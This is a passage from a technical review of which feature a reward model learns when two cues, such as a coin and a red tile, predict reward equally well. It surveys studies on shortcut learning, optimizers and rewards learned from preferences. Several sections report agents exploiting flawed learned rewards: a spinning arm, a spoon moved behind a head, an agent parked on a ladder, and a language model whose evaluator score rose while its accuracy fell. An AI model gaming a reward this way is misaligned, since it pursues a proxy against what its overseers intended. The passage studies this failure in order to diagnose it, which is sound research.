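Other results count against a built-in bias towards shape. *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) found that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images differed greatly in accuracy on negatives, which keep the shapes but change the colours. It concluded that convolutional networks have no intrinsic shape bias. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) used simple drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation predicted the label equally well. All three types of network tested relied on colour by far the most, with little variation over ten random starts.

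The details of the mazes may matter more. Feinman and Lake point out in *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) that a network can identify a colour from a single pixel but has to represent a whole arrangement of pixels to identify a shape. In the original yellow-line mazes, objects were often only a few pixels in size, so there was little shape to learn. Brown and Young drew theirs at 16 by 16 pixels. But size can't be the full explanation, since most of Ramanauskas and Şimşek's agents also preferred the yellow gem to the red line when the shapes were clearly visible.

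The colours and backgrounds could explain some of the remaining difference. A yellow line on black appears in the red and green channels, and changing it to red removes it from the green channel. Brown and Young's floor must have been lighter than their black goals for the agents to see them. On a light floor, red and blue crosses both appear dark in the green channel, so an agent that learned to find one could also find the other. That would favour shape, although neither study tested this. The studies also used different shapes and networks. All of these factors affect how easily a network can extract and use a feature, and an experiment would have to vary them one at a time to find out which made the difference.

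### Latent policy gradients

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's choices from its training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the 4.8 million weights in an agent's network with ten numbers and simulates how training would change those numbers.

The ten numbers, w, are the latent variables, as many as there are colours and shapes. A list φ describes each object, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 everywhere else. A 10-by-10 matrix S, the saliency matrix, controls how quickly each feature gains value and how much training on one feature affects the others. The value of an object is then

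v = φ · Sw

If the maze contains one object, the model's probability that the agent reaches it is p = e^v / (1 + e^v). If it contains two, a and b, the probability of reaching a is e^(v_a) / (e^(v_a) + e^(v_b) + 1), where the 1 stands for reaching neither.

Simulated training on a single goal tries to increase the objective

J = p + τ h(p)

where p is the probability of reaching the goal and h(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p) is the entropy, which is highest when p is ½. The entropy term allows for imperfect agents, and τ sets its weight. For each stage of training, the method takes 100 steps uphill on J. Each step changes w by

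(1 − τv) p(1 − p) Sᵀφ

The changes shrink to zero as v approaches 1/τ. The fitted τ is 0.698, so this happens at v ≈ 1.43, where the agent reaches its goal about 81% of the time. The next stage starts from the w that the previous stage produced.

A simplified case shows how these updates reproduce the effects of earlier goals. Suppose all features are equally strong and independent, every latent variable starts at 0, and 1/τ is 1.4. Training on a red diamond raises red and diamond by equal amounts until they add up to 1.4. If a red cross comes next, its value is already 0.7 because it is red, so training adds only the remaining 0.7, split equally between red and cross.

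| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red cross | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

The first shape keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Red gains more value, and the second shape gains half of what it would have gained alone. With a blue diamond and a red cross, all four features would end at 0.7, whichever came first.

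In the full method, Brown and Young fitted the predicted outcomes to the observed ones by adjusting 57 parameters shared by all 298 agents (55 entries of S, τ and a common starting value for w). The fitted matrix gives a measure of each feature's strength: 8.9 for cross, 6.1 for ring and plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for diamond and 1.6 for black. Red ranks above diamond but below the other three training shapes, which agrees with the behaviour of the red-cross and red-diamond agents.

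The next table shows how well the method predicted agents whose training histories were not used to fit it. The numbers are Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far the predicted frequencies are from the observed ones. Lower is better, and zero is a perfect match.

| Model | Random quarter of histories held out | Fitted on one-stage agents, tested on two-stage | Fitted without extra objects, tested with them |
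|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Same, ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Same, using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Equal chance for each outcome | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

For comparison, scores fitted directly to each agent's choices reached 0.092. The method closes more than three quarters of the gap between guessing and a direct fit, without using any behaviour from the agents it predicts. The comparison with the last-stage model shows that earlier training matters. Order adds little on average, partly because it has no effect on one-stage agents and little on those whose goals share no feature. Brown and Young suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

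When fitted to all the data, the model predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear cases. Accuracy fell to 79.03% when episodes in which the agent reached neither object were excluded, so part of the model's success lies in predicting whether the agent will pursue anything at all. The model also needs behavioural data for every feature, so nobody could have used it to predict, before observing any agents, that crosses would be stronger than diamonds. The held-out agents had trained on new combinations of goals, but the colours and shapes in those goals also appeared in the data used for fitting.

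### Consequences for testing a reward head

The same uncertainty applies to the coin and the red tile. These experiments give no general rule for predicting whether a reward head will use colour or shape, even though colour may seem easier to learn. The experimenter has to measure the head's reliance on both, preferably with several colours and shapes, and check that both features are visible at the resolution the network receives. Unlike watching an agent move, reading the head directly requires no correction for accidental contacts.

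A single training run is not enough either. Brown and Young used one seed for each training history and argue that having many related histories serves a similar purpose to using several seeds. That is reasonable for averages over many agents, but an individual result, such as the red-diamond agent, could be partly due to chance. If one seed in ten produces an unusual rule, five runs have a 59% chance of missing it, and thirty runs have about a 4% chance. Good training performance won't reveal the unusual seeds. Ritter and colleagues' 15 networks had almost identical accuracy, but their preference for shape varied considerably.

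Experimenters also need to fix the training order or vary it deliberately, especially if the head has already learned a task that shares a colour or shape with the new one. A head that already predicts 1 for anything red makes no error when red crosses begin to earn a reward of 1, so its training loss doesn't push it to learn about crosses. Psychologists call the corresponding effect in animals blocking. The Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning predicts blocking, and Brown and Young note that their method resembles this model. If reward heads show the same effect, experimenters could use it to influence which feature a head learns, for example by rewarding the agent for bare red tiles before introducing the coins.

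## Synthetic data: what decides which of two predictive features is learned

Researchers generate every input in a synthetic dataset from a formula, so they can vary one property of a feature at a time, which is hard to do in a maze. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varies two properties separately. Predictivity is how reliably a feature indicates the correct label, and availability is how easily a network can extract the feature from the input and use it.

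They studied networks that rely too much on a more available "shortcut" feature and too little on a more predictive "core" feature. The red tile and the coin are a similar pair, except that the tile is exactly as predictive as the coin in correlated training.

### Two features in one input

Each example starts with a label, y, which is +1 or −1, and two numbers, z_s for the shortcut feature and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on yμ_s or yμ_c. The larger μ is, the more often the number has the same sign as the label. That frequency is the feature's predictivity, ρ, and the experimenters get the value they want by setting

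μ = √2 erf⁻¹(2ρ − 1)

where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. A predictivity of 0.9 needs a μ of about 1.28, and 0.85 needs about 1.04.

The network does not receive z_s and z_c directly. The procedure multiplies each by a scale, α, which Hermann and colleagues call its amplification, and by a random direction, w, which is a list of 100 numbers. The input is the sum:

x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

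Amplifying a feature more is like giving the network more copies of it or widening its range. The experimenters can also make a feature less available by "nesting" it, or passing it through the layers of a random network that the learner then has to undo.

After training, they tested each network on a 30-by-30 grid of values of z_s and z_c. On half of the grid the two features point to opposite labels. The network's reliance on the shortcut is

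reliance = (2/n) ( |Σ ŷ sign(z_s)| − |Σ ŷ sign(z_c)| )

where n is the number of test inputs, here 900, and ŷ is the network's prediction, coded as 0 or 1. A network that uses only the shortcut predicts 1 for the 450 inputs where z_s is positive. The first sum is then 450 and the second cancels to zero, so the score is 1. A network that uses only the core feature scores −1, and one that uses both equally scores 0.

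Since the shortcut carries real information about the label, even a perfect statistician would use it to some extent. Hermann and colleagues therefore subtract the score of the statistically optimal classifier:

shortcut bias = reliance of the network − reliance of the optimal classifier

In the main experiments, the core feature had a predictivity of 0.9, and the core and shortcut features had a correlation of 0.6 among examples with the same label. If the shortcut's predictivity is 0.85, the optimal classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times as much weight as the shortcut.

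### When availability outweighs predictivity

The standard network had eight layers and used ReLU, an activation function that replaces negative values with zero. It trained on 3,200 examples, and the results are averages over ten runs. When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, the network relied more on the one with higher amplification. If the difference in amplification was large enough, it relied more on the shortcut even when the shortcut was less predictive.

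The bias also depended on the network's depth and activation function. Deeper networks were more biased in tests with a shortcut amplified 64 times as much as the core feature and a predictivity of 0.85. With both predictivities at 0.9 and an amplification ratio of 32, networks with ReLU or tanh (a smooth S-shaped curve) were more biased than linear networks, which generally showed little bias.

In a mathematical analysis, Hermann and colleagues also found that a very wide ReLU network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of scale and μ. By this rule, the network is more sensitive to a shortcut with a predictivity of 0.85 than to a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 once the shortcut's scale is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's. The rule gives the direction of the bias but not its size. Its derivation assumes tightly clustered data and approximates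 the network's behaviour with a quadratic function.

In an image version of the experiment, the shortcut was a circle and the core feature a square, and each feature's value set its shape's colour. A feature's availability was the number of pixels its shape covered. The image classifier ResNet-18 became more biased towards the circle as the circle grew. At four times the relative size, it favoured the circle even when the circle was less predictive than the square. In a test with photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or removing the background's colour made classifiers rely more on the bird.

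Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, propose a way to measure availability in datasets not generated from a formula. They calculate how strongly a training step on one example changes the network's output on every other example. These effects determine which patterns the network learns fastest, and a feature is highly available if the labels it implies match those patterns. The measured availability of a patch added to images of handwritten digits rose when they enlarged it from 1 by 1 to 7 by 7 pixels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) likewise found that networks first learn the features that account for most of the variance in the raw data. Colour accounted for about 25% of the variance in its coloured digits. A red tile that fills a whole square of the maze would probably be more available than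 a small coin for the same reason.

### A linear reward predictor under perfect correlation

In these experiments the two features sometimes disagreed during training. When they never disagree, scale matters even to a linear model, as a small example shows. Suppose a reward predictor has two inputs. One equals a_s when the agent is on a red tile, the other equals a_c when it reaches a coin, and both are otherwise zero. The prediction is each input times its weight, added together. In correlated training, any weights u_s and u_c fit perfectly if

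a_s u_s + a_c u_c = 1

Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes each weight in proportion to the error and to that weight's input. If a_s is 2, a_c is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, training on a rewarded step goes as follows:

| Updates | Tile weight | Coin weight | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.175 | 0.875 |
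| Limit | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 |

The tile's weight is always twice the coin's because its input is twice as large. The tile then contributes 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 of the predicted reward and the coin contributes 0.2. In general,

tile's share = a_s² / (a_s² + a_c²)

The scale is squared because it affects both how fast the weight grows and the size of the input that the weight multiplies. If the two features were tested separately, this predictor would give 0.8 for a bare red tile and 0.2 for a coin on a grey tile. Copying a feature also increases its share. If an input contains six copies of one feature and one of another, as in the dish mazes of Abdel Sadek and colleagues, a linear predictor trained this way gives the copied feature a share of 6/7.

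Of all the weights that fit the data, these have the smallest sum of squares, so they are called the minimum-norm solution. *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* (2024) explains why gradient descent finds it. If the weights start at zero, they can only be combinations of the training inputs, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit of that form. More generally, *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (2018) shows that gradient descent on a linear model converges to the exact fit closest to its starting point. A predictor that started with weights of 0 for the tile and 1 for the coin would already have no error, so gradient descent would leave those weights unchanged. Random starting weights would therefore give different shares for different seeds.

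The formula doesn't predict the shares for DreamerV3's reward head, even though the head's output weights start at zero. The head has a different loss, and the latent state that feeds it keeps changing during training.

### Why linear models can still look unbiased

Hermann and colleagues' linear networks showed little bias because the two features were imperfectly correlated. The examples where the features differ show how much each one contributes, so only one set of weights gives the lowest error. Gradient descent then converges to that least-squares solution, as *Minimum weight norm models do not always generalize well for over-parameterized problems* (2018) explains. Doubling a feature's scale halves its weight and leaves the predictions unchanged.

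But reaching that solution can take a long time. Suppose 1% of the training examples in the maze show a bare red tile with no reward. The best weights are now 0 for the tile and 1 for the coin, but gradient descent corrects the error in how the weight is split between the features about 600 times more slowly than the error that shows up on ordinary examples. If training stopped early, the predictor would still be close to the 0.8 and 0.2 split.

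Hermann and colleagues also prove that wide linear networks are unbiased, but their proof measures something different from the minimum-norm example. They examine how the overall pattern of the network's function responds when one feature is rescaled, and for a linear network that response is the same for both features. The function they derive still gives equally predictive features the shares given by the formula above. The two results can seem contradictory because the proof assumes data so tightly clustered that the features are almost perfectly correlated.

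Lim and colleagues found another way for a linear network to favour a shortcut, even when the data determine a best answer. They consider images that fall into groups, some large, where the shortcut agrees with the label, and some small, where it doesn't. In the simplest case, the correct output for the centre of each group is 1 or −1, and the size of the trained network's output there is

πm² / (v + πm²)

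where π is the group's share of the data, m is the distance of its centre from zero and v is the average variance within groups. If m is 1 and v is 0.1, a group with 47.5% of the data gets an output of 0.83 and a group with 2.5% gets 0.2. If v is close to zero, both get nearly 1. The imbalance therefore matters only when images vary within their groups, as real ones do.

### The optimizer

Most networks are trained with a variant of gradient descent, and the choice of variant can change the result. Adam, a popular variant, rescales each weight's updates by the recent size of its gradients. In its simplest form, it moves every weight by the same amount at each step, regardless of input size. In the maze example, both weights would then grow together to ⅓, and the tile's share would be ⅔ instead of 0.8.

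Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Rich and the Simple*, found a difference in the same direction in nonlinear networks. Their first image experiment was close to a separated test. In training, every handwritten 0 had a red patch in the corner, and every 1 and 2 had a green one. For testing, they swapped the colours. A small network trained with Adam still classified 86% of the digits correctly, compared with 66.6% for one trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which applies plain gradient descent to small batches of data.

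Another of their experiments shows that a network can represent a feature that its output hardly uses. Each image had a digit in the top half, which matched the label 95% of the time, and a car or truck in the bottom half, which always matched the label. On test images, networks trained with SGD averaged less than 1% accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of digit and vehicle. When the experimenters retrained only the last layer, on data where all four combinations were equally common, accuracy on the worst combination rose to 71%. For networks trained with Adam, it rose from 14% to 85%.

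### When more data changes the preferred feature

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict how the amount of data affects a network's choice. They compare learning to compressing a list of labels. A compressed file would need to contain a rule for predicting the labels, plus corrections wherever the rule predicts poorly. For N examples, the total length in bits, leaving out a part that is the same for every rule, is

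L + N × D

where L is the length of the rule and D is the average number of extra bits per example that its poor predictions cost. A simple rule has a small L, so it wins when there are few examples. A more complex rule wins if it predicts better and there are enough examples to repay its greater length. The switch comes at

N = (L_complex − L_simple) / (D_simple − D_complex)

Suppose the tile rule takes 100 bits to describe and the coin rule takes 600. Because some red tiles are bare, the tile rule also needs 0.05 more bits per example than the coin rule. The network should switch to the coin rule after 10,000 examples, when those extra bits add up to the 500-bit difference between the rules. If bare tiles are more common and the tile rule needs 0.1 more bits per example, the network should switch after 5,000. In correlated training the two rules predict equally well, so no amount of data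 causes a switch.

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on small networks that had to decide whether a handwritten digit was 5 or higher. In one version, the digit's shape always predicted the label correctly and its colour did so 75% of the time. The networks relied on colour when they had little data and on shape when they had more. In another version, shape was right only 85% of the time, but a hidden watermark combined with the colour revealed the label to a network that had memorized 100 watermark patterns. The networks relied on shape with a moderate amount of data and switched to the watermark with a large amount. More data can therefore lead a network away from the intended feature if a complex proxy predicts the training labels better.

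Across many settings, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. The networks switched gradually, though, not suddenly as the theory predicts. To estimate L, the experimenters also had to train networks on each feature alone and measure how much data the networks needed to learn it. The theory can predict which feature a network learns when both are present, but only after someone has measured how hard each one is to learn.

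Training time also affects whether a network learns a complex feature. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained networks on rows of bits, where the label depended on whether a hidden half of the bits contained an odd or even number of ones. Longer rows make this feature less available. With 18 bits and 10,000 updates, a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) reached a test accuracy of 76% with 8,000 training examples, but only 50% (chance) with 80,000. When Paren increased the updates in proportion to the data, accuracy with the larger set rose to 100%. Adding mazes without adding updates could likewise make a reward head less likely to learn a complex feature.

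### Changing the activation function

In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used a program to design new activation functions, rather than comparing standard ones as Hermann and colleagues did. Their training images combined a handwritten digit with a small CIFAR-10 photograph, and both parts indicated the label. In each of two tests, only one part indicated the label, and the other came from a random class. An ordinary ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, and its accuracy was no better than chance when only the photograph indicated the label.

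The program represented an activation function as a line through about 50 adjustable points. It repeatedly trained a new network with the current function, measured the network's performance on validation images where only one part was informative, and adjusted the points to improve that performance. Teney and colleagues ran this search once with the digit as the informative part and once with the photograph. Networks trained from scratch with the resulting functions relied more on the corresponding part, although their training images were as ambiguous as before.

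Accuracy on the photographs still stayed below that of a network trained on unambiguous photographs, and with long enough training the networks went back to relying mainly on the simpler feature. Measuring a reward head only at the end of training could miss such a change. The method also needs examples that separate the two features to design the function, so it can't identify the intended feature from correlated data alone.

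### What an experimenter can set

These studies suggest several variables for an experiment on a reward head:

| Variable | How to set it in the coin-and-tile mazes |
|---|---|
| Predictivity | Change how often the coin and the red tile appear apart in training |
| Availability | Change the size or contrast of either feature, or replace the plain red with a complicated pattern |
| Network | Change the depth or activation function of the reward head |
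| Training method | Change the optimizer or the starting weights |
| Amount of training | Change the number of mazes and the number of updates separately |

All of this evidence comes from supervised classification, in which a network learns from a fixed set of labelled examples. A world-model agent collects its own examples, so if it starts to seek out red tiles, it changes how often they appear in its reward head's training data. Rewards may also be rare, and the latent state must support other predictions too. Networks can also learn different solutions when they predict a number instead of a class. When Teney and colleagues had networks output a digit's class as a number, ReLU networks became less accurate, and the best activation functions were more irregular than those for classification. DreamerV3's reward head is closer to a classifier because it predicts probabilities over bins,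 but none of these studies involved training a network to predict an agent's reward.

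## Reward functions learned from preferences that rely on the wrong feature

When a task has no ready-made reward, researchers often learn one from people's choices. They show a person two trajectories, ask which is better, and train a network to predict the answers. The network then scores situations much as a reward head does. Several groups have examined which features these networks use.

The usual method assumes that people choose according to total reward. If R(A) and R(B) are the predicted rewards of two trajectories, added up over all their steps, the probability of choosing B is

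P(B over A) = e^R(B) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Under the Bradley–Terry model, if B's total reward is two points higher than A's, the person has an 88% chance of choosing B. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

A reward head learns from more precise information than a reward function fitted to preferences. When the maze agent earns a reward of 1, the head receives that number for that step. A comparison gives at most one bit of information about two whole trajectories, so the fitted function could put the reward on the coin, on the tile or on the steps that usually lead there. The zero point is also arbitrary, because adding 5 to both trajectories' total rewards doesn't change the predicted preference probabilities. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that in language models, the added constant can differ from one prompt to the next. A score of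 0.8 for a bare red tile therefore means little until the experimenter compares it with another score.

### Accurate comparisons, failed policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues used three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm has to bring its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching, it scratches a spot on a person's arm. Each task has a known true reward, so they could label comparisons between trajectories without asking people. They trained an expert on the true reward, then replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones to get trajectories of varying quality. They fitted a reward function to 52,326 comparisons and trained a new agent on it for a million steps. The table compares that agent with one trained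 on the true reward, averaged over three seeds.

| Task | Held-out comparisons predicted correctly | Success: learned reward | Success: true reward | True return: learned reward | True return: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | −42.7 | −5.6 |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | −27.4 | 128.9 |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | −47.2 | 248.4 |

The experimenters scored both agents with the learned reward to check that the failure came from the reward function and not from the agent's training. In every task, the agent with the worse true return got the higher score. In Reacher, for example, that agent scored 45.0 and the successful agent scored 3.4.

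The Reacher agent folded its arm and spun. In the training data, high speed correlated slightly with high reward, so the learned function gave a small bonus for speed. The agent could make that bonus very large by spinning faster than the arm did in any training example. In Feeding, the function used the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth, when it should have used the distance. The two match while the spoon is in front of the face, where it stayed in nearly all the training trajectories. The agent moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

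Held-out accuracy did not reveal these errors because the held-out comparisons came from the same mixture of expert and random behaviour as the training ones. If the coin and the tile always coincide in both sets, a reward function that uses the tile will have the same held-out accuracy as one that uses the coin. Reinforcement learning then maximises the predicted reward, which can take the agent into situations that none of the comparisons covered.

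Tien and colleagues next removed distractor features, the inputs that play no part in the true reward. In Reacher, these included the angles and speeds of the joints, and the agent did better the more of them the researchers removed. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, because the misleading input there was the spoon's position relative to the mouth, which the true reward depends on. Networks can therefore misuse a feature that belongs in the reward, and a test that only separates the coin from the tile could miss such an error.

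More data helped in only some tasks. As the number of comparisons grew from 780 to 7,140 and then 52,326, the success rate in Feeding rose from 6% to 44% and then 60%. The success rate in Itch Scratching never exceeded 1.3%. In Reacher, it rose from 4% to 10%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

Experiments with larger networks and noisy labels also showed that a good fit can be misleading. The experimenters measured how far each learned reward was from the true one using EPIC, a distance that ignores differences that don't affect which policy is best. A larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one on the training states (0.210 against 0.233), but further from it on the states that the agent reached (0.707 against 0.598). Noisy labels had a similar effect when simulated users chose the worse trajectory in about 3% of pairs. Some reward functions with a validation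 accuracy of 99.5% led to worse behaviour than others with 98.5% that were trained on less data.

The intended feature also has to be available to the network. When the experimenters hid the food from the reward function, the Feeding agent brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food, and succeeded only 4% of the time. An agent trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food. MuZero's reward head could have the same problem if its latent state omits the coin. In Itch Scratching, the reward function received all the positions and forces that define a scratch but did not learn to combine them. Performance improved greatly when the experimenters added an input directly indicating whether a scratch had occurred.

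Collecting new comparisons while the agent learned did not solve the problem either, at least in a preliminary test with 50 rounds of retraining. DreamerV3's reward head also keeps learning from the agent's latest experience, but it receives the true reward for each new step, which corrects it more directly than a comparison would.

### Choosing comparisons and asking for reasons

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built six gridworld tasks with misleading cues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and calms when it stops. If the agent walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, although the agent could calm the water by stopping anywhere. In the other three, the goal is usually in one place or the object to fetch is usually yellow. These cues hold in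 90% of the training environments, and the test environments remove the correlation.

Their remedy, IMPEC, keeps a probability distribution over the network's weights and selects the trajectory whose rank would most reduce uncertainty about them. It then makes enough comparison queries to place that trajectory in a sorted list. If A beats B and B beats C, the method adds "A beats C" to the training data without another query. The next table gives the average true return over five seeds, with IMPEC and the standard method using the same total number of queries. A small p-value means that chance alone would rarely produce an advantage this large for IMPEC.

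| Task | Misleading cue | Standard method | IMPEC | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Calm water | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Dynamic Obstacles | Calm water | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava-Position | Usual goal position | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Go to Door | Door in the upper wall | 1.58 | 1.67 | 0.37 |
| Fetch | Yellow key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |

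Chen and colleagues describe the statistical evidence as not particularly strong. The averages also hide large differences between seeds, because some runs learned the goal and others learned the cue. In Lava, the standard method's standard deviation was 12.83, larger than its average return, while IMPEC's was 1.97. In another comparison with 25 seeds per method, the standard method failed six times and IMPEC twice. The standard method needed ten times as much data to get results as consistent as IMPEC's.

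IMPEC can only choose among existing trajectories. If an agent stopped away from the goal in one of them, a comparison can show that calm water is not what matters. In the correlated mazes, no trajectory separates the coin from the tile, so IMPEC would have no useful comparison to choose.

People's reasons for their choices can show which feature matters when the comparisons don't. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to pick up a box large enough for toys. In every comparison the large box is red and the small one blue, so colour and size explain the choices equally well. The method also asks the person for a reason, such as "because it picks up the large box". A language model turns the reason into a vector, and the method splits the network's representation of each trajectory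 into a part along that vector and a remainder. It then trains the network so that the part along the vector accounts for the choice. In tests with the colours swapped and in other shifted conditions, Hwang and colleagues report up to 1.5 times the accuracy of the methods they compared it with. The comparisons are still ambiguous, so the improvement depends on people being able to name the right feature.

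### When the learned reward includes future reward

People may also choose a trajectory because of what they expect to happen after it ends. If one trajectory ends beside a coin and another in a far corner, a person may prefer the first although neither has earned anything yet. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study the error that results, in which the learned reward mixes the reward of a state with its value, the future reward one can expect from there. They define it by the equation

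c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V

where r̂ is the learned reward, r the true reward and V the value under the best policy. The constants c (which is positive) and k allow for differences in scale and zero point. The degree of conflation, β, is greater than 0 and at most 1.

Their example has three states. The agent can move from a waiting state to an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point, and then to a goal, where it earns M points. It then returns to the waiting state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability, ε. If M is 20 and ε is 1%, repeating this loop earns about 0.19 points per step. If the learned reward gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1, because the goal usually comes next, the loop appears to earn 0.21 points per step, but staying in the intermediate state appears to earn 1. An agent that maximizes the learned reward therefore stays there and actually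 loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result. Marklund and colleagues prove that even slight conflation has this effect if M is large enough and ε small enough.

They also prove that standard preference learning can produce complete conflation. Suppose people compare single moves from the same state and take expected future reward into account, while the fitting method assumes they consider only reward already earned. With unlimited data and comparisons that connect all the states, the learned reward equals the value plus a constant.

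Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on learned rewards in 2018. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to use a ladder on its way to a key. One agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. The learned reward was high on that rung because true reward usually followed. The agent could collect the learned reward indefinitely by staying there, whereas finishing the level would have ended the game.

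The agent's behaviour alone does not reveal which error occurred, because it would also stay on the ladder if the reward function had learned the appearance of the top rung as a proxy feature. To tell the two errors apart, an experimenter could change what can happen next while leaving the suspected proxy as it is. In the maze, the experimenter could place the agent one step from a coin, read the learned reward, and then add a wall that cuts the coin off. The score should fall if the function includes future reward, but change little if it relies on red floor. In the second case, changing the floor to grey should lower the score. The function might also have learned that being near a coin is good without taking walls into account, so the experimenter should vary the distance to the coin as well. In small mazes, the experimenter can calculate the expected future reward exactly and estimate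 how much of the score it explains, alongside the coin and the tile.

A reward head is less likely to make this error. Its training target is zero at every step before the agent reaches the coin, so predicting a reward early increases its loss.

### Several hypotheses and one human choice

An experimenter can look for several reward functions that fit equally well, instead of accepting the one that training happens to produce. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues did this in *CoinRun* with an algorithm called ACE. They gave ACE rewarded and unrewarded examples from the ordinary levels. The agent then explored 50 levels with the coin moved, without receiving any reward, and ACE used the new images to produce two reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right-hand end and the other to getting the coin.

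A person can choose between the two reward functions by looking at one high-scoring image for each, which provides one bit of information. After another 100,000 training steps on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent. An agent that maximized the average of the two functions, with no human choice, reached 65.42%. Armstrong and colleagues do not explain how ACE finds its hypotheses, because the algorithm is proprietary. They describe a published method, DivDis, that trains one network with several outputs and penalizes the outputs for sharing information on unlabelled data.

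The same idea works with more than two hypotheses. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) train a network with many outputs, then use one to five labelled examples to give more weight to the outputs that predict them best. Suppose a coin hypothesis and a tile hypothesis start with equal weight, and a person prefers a coin on a grey tile to a bare red tile. If the coin hypothesis gave that choice an 88% probability and the tile hypothesis 12%, Bayes' rule raises the weight of the coin hypothesis to 88%. A second such choice raises it to 98%. Lee and colleagues report a 20% improvement in accuracy across 32 tasks that involved adapting to individual users.

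If two hypotheses about the reward fit the training data but predict different rewards for a bare red tile, the data are not enough to determine that tile's reward. The experimenter can use this difference to decide where to ask for feedback, but it does not show which hypothesis is right. The hypotheses can also differ over something irrelevant, such as the colour of the walls.

Agreement is weaker evidence because all the hypotheses may share an error. If a large red tile is much easier to detect than a small coin, ten networks with different seeds could all rely on the tile and be confidently wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) distinguishes mathematically between errors specific to one judge, which cause disagreement and tend to cancel in the average, and errors common to all the judges, which cause no disagreement and remain in the average. In *Reinforcement Learning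 from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the combined judgement of several evaluators at first improved at school mathematics problems. With longer training, its score from the evaluators kept rising while its accuracy fell.

Methods like ACE reduce this risk by actively looking for hypotheses that differ, but they need unlabelled examples in which the features come apart.

### Planted cues in language models

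Developers also use preferences to train reward models for language models. These are typically language models with a final layer that scores each response. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) describes a puzzle about foods with a built-in proxy. Each list contained four items from one category and one from another, and the correct answer was the odd one out. If every training list has four fruits, "choose the odd one out" and "choose the item that isn't a fruit" always give the same answer.

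Wu and Choudhury then tested the models on lists with four items from a different category. Average accuracy over 20 combinations of training and test categories was 31.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. They conclude that the models had probably learned "not the source category", meaning the category that supplied the four items in training. They did not test this rule directly, and it probably isn't the full explanation, because a model following it would score only about 15% if the odd item came equally often from each of the other categories. The odd item would then belong to the source category in a quarter of the test lists, and the model would always reject it. In the remaining lists, all five items would satisfy the rule, so the model would have to guess. Results for individual combinations ranged from 9.1% to 70.8%, so some models had probably learned much more of the intended rule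 than others. A sharper test would be to score the lists with an odd item from the source category separately, since a model following the proxy rule would get all of them wrong.

Wu and Choudhury's own method raised the average to 55.9%. It trains the model to represent unlabelled lists from the test category in the same way as the training lists, while still fitting the training preferences. They acknowledge that this can fail. If the training lists have four fruits and a vegetable and the test lists have four vegetables and a fruit, the model could match the two sets and still rely on the feature "not fruit".

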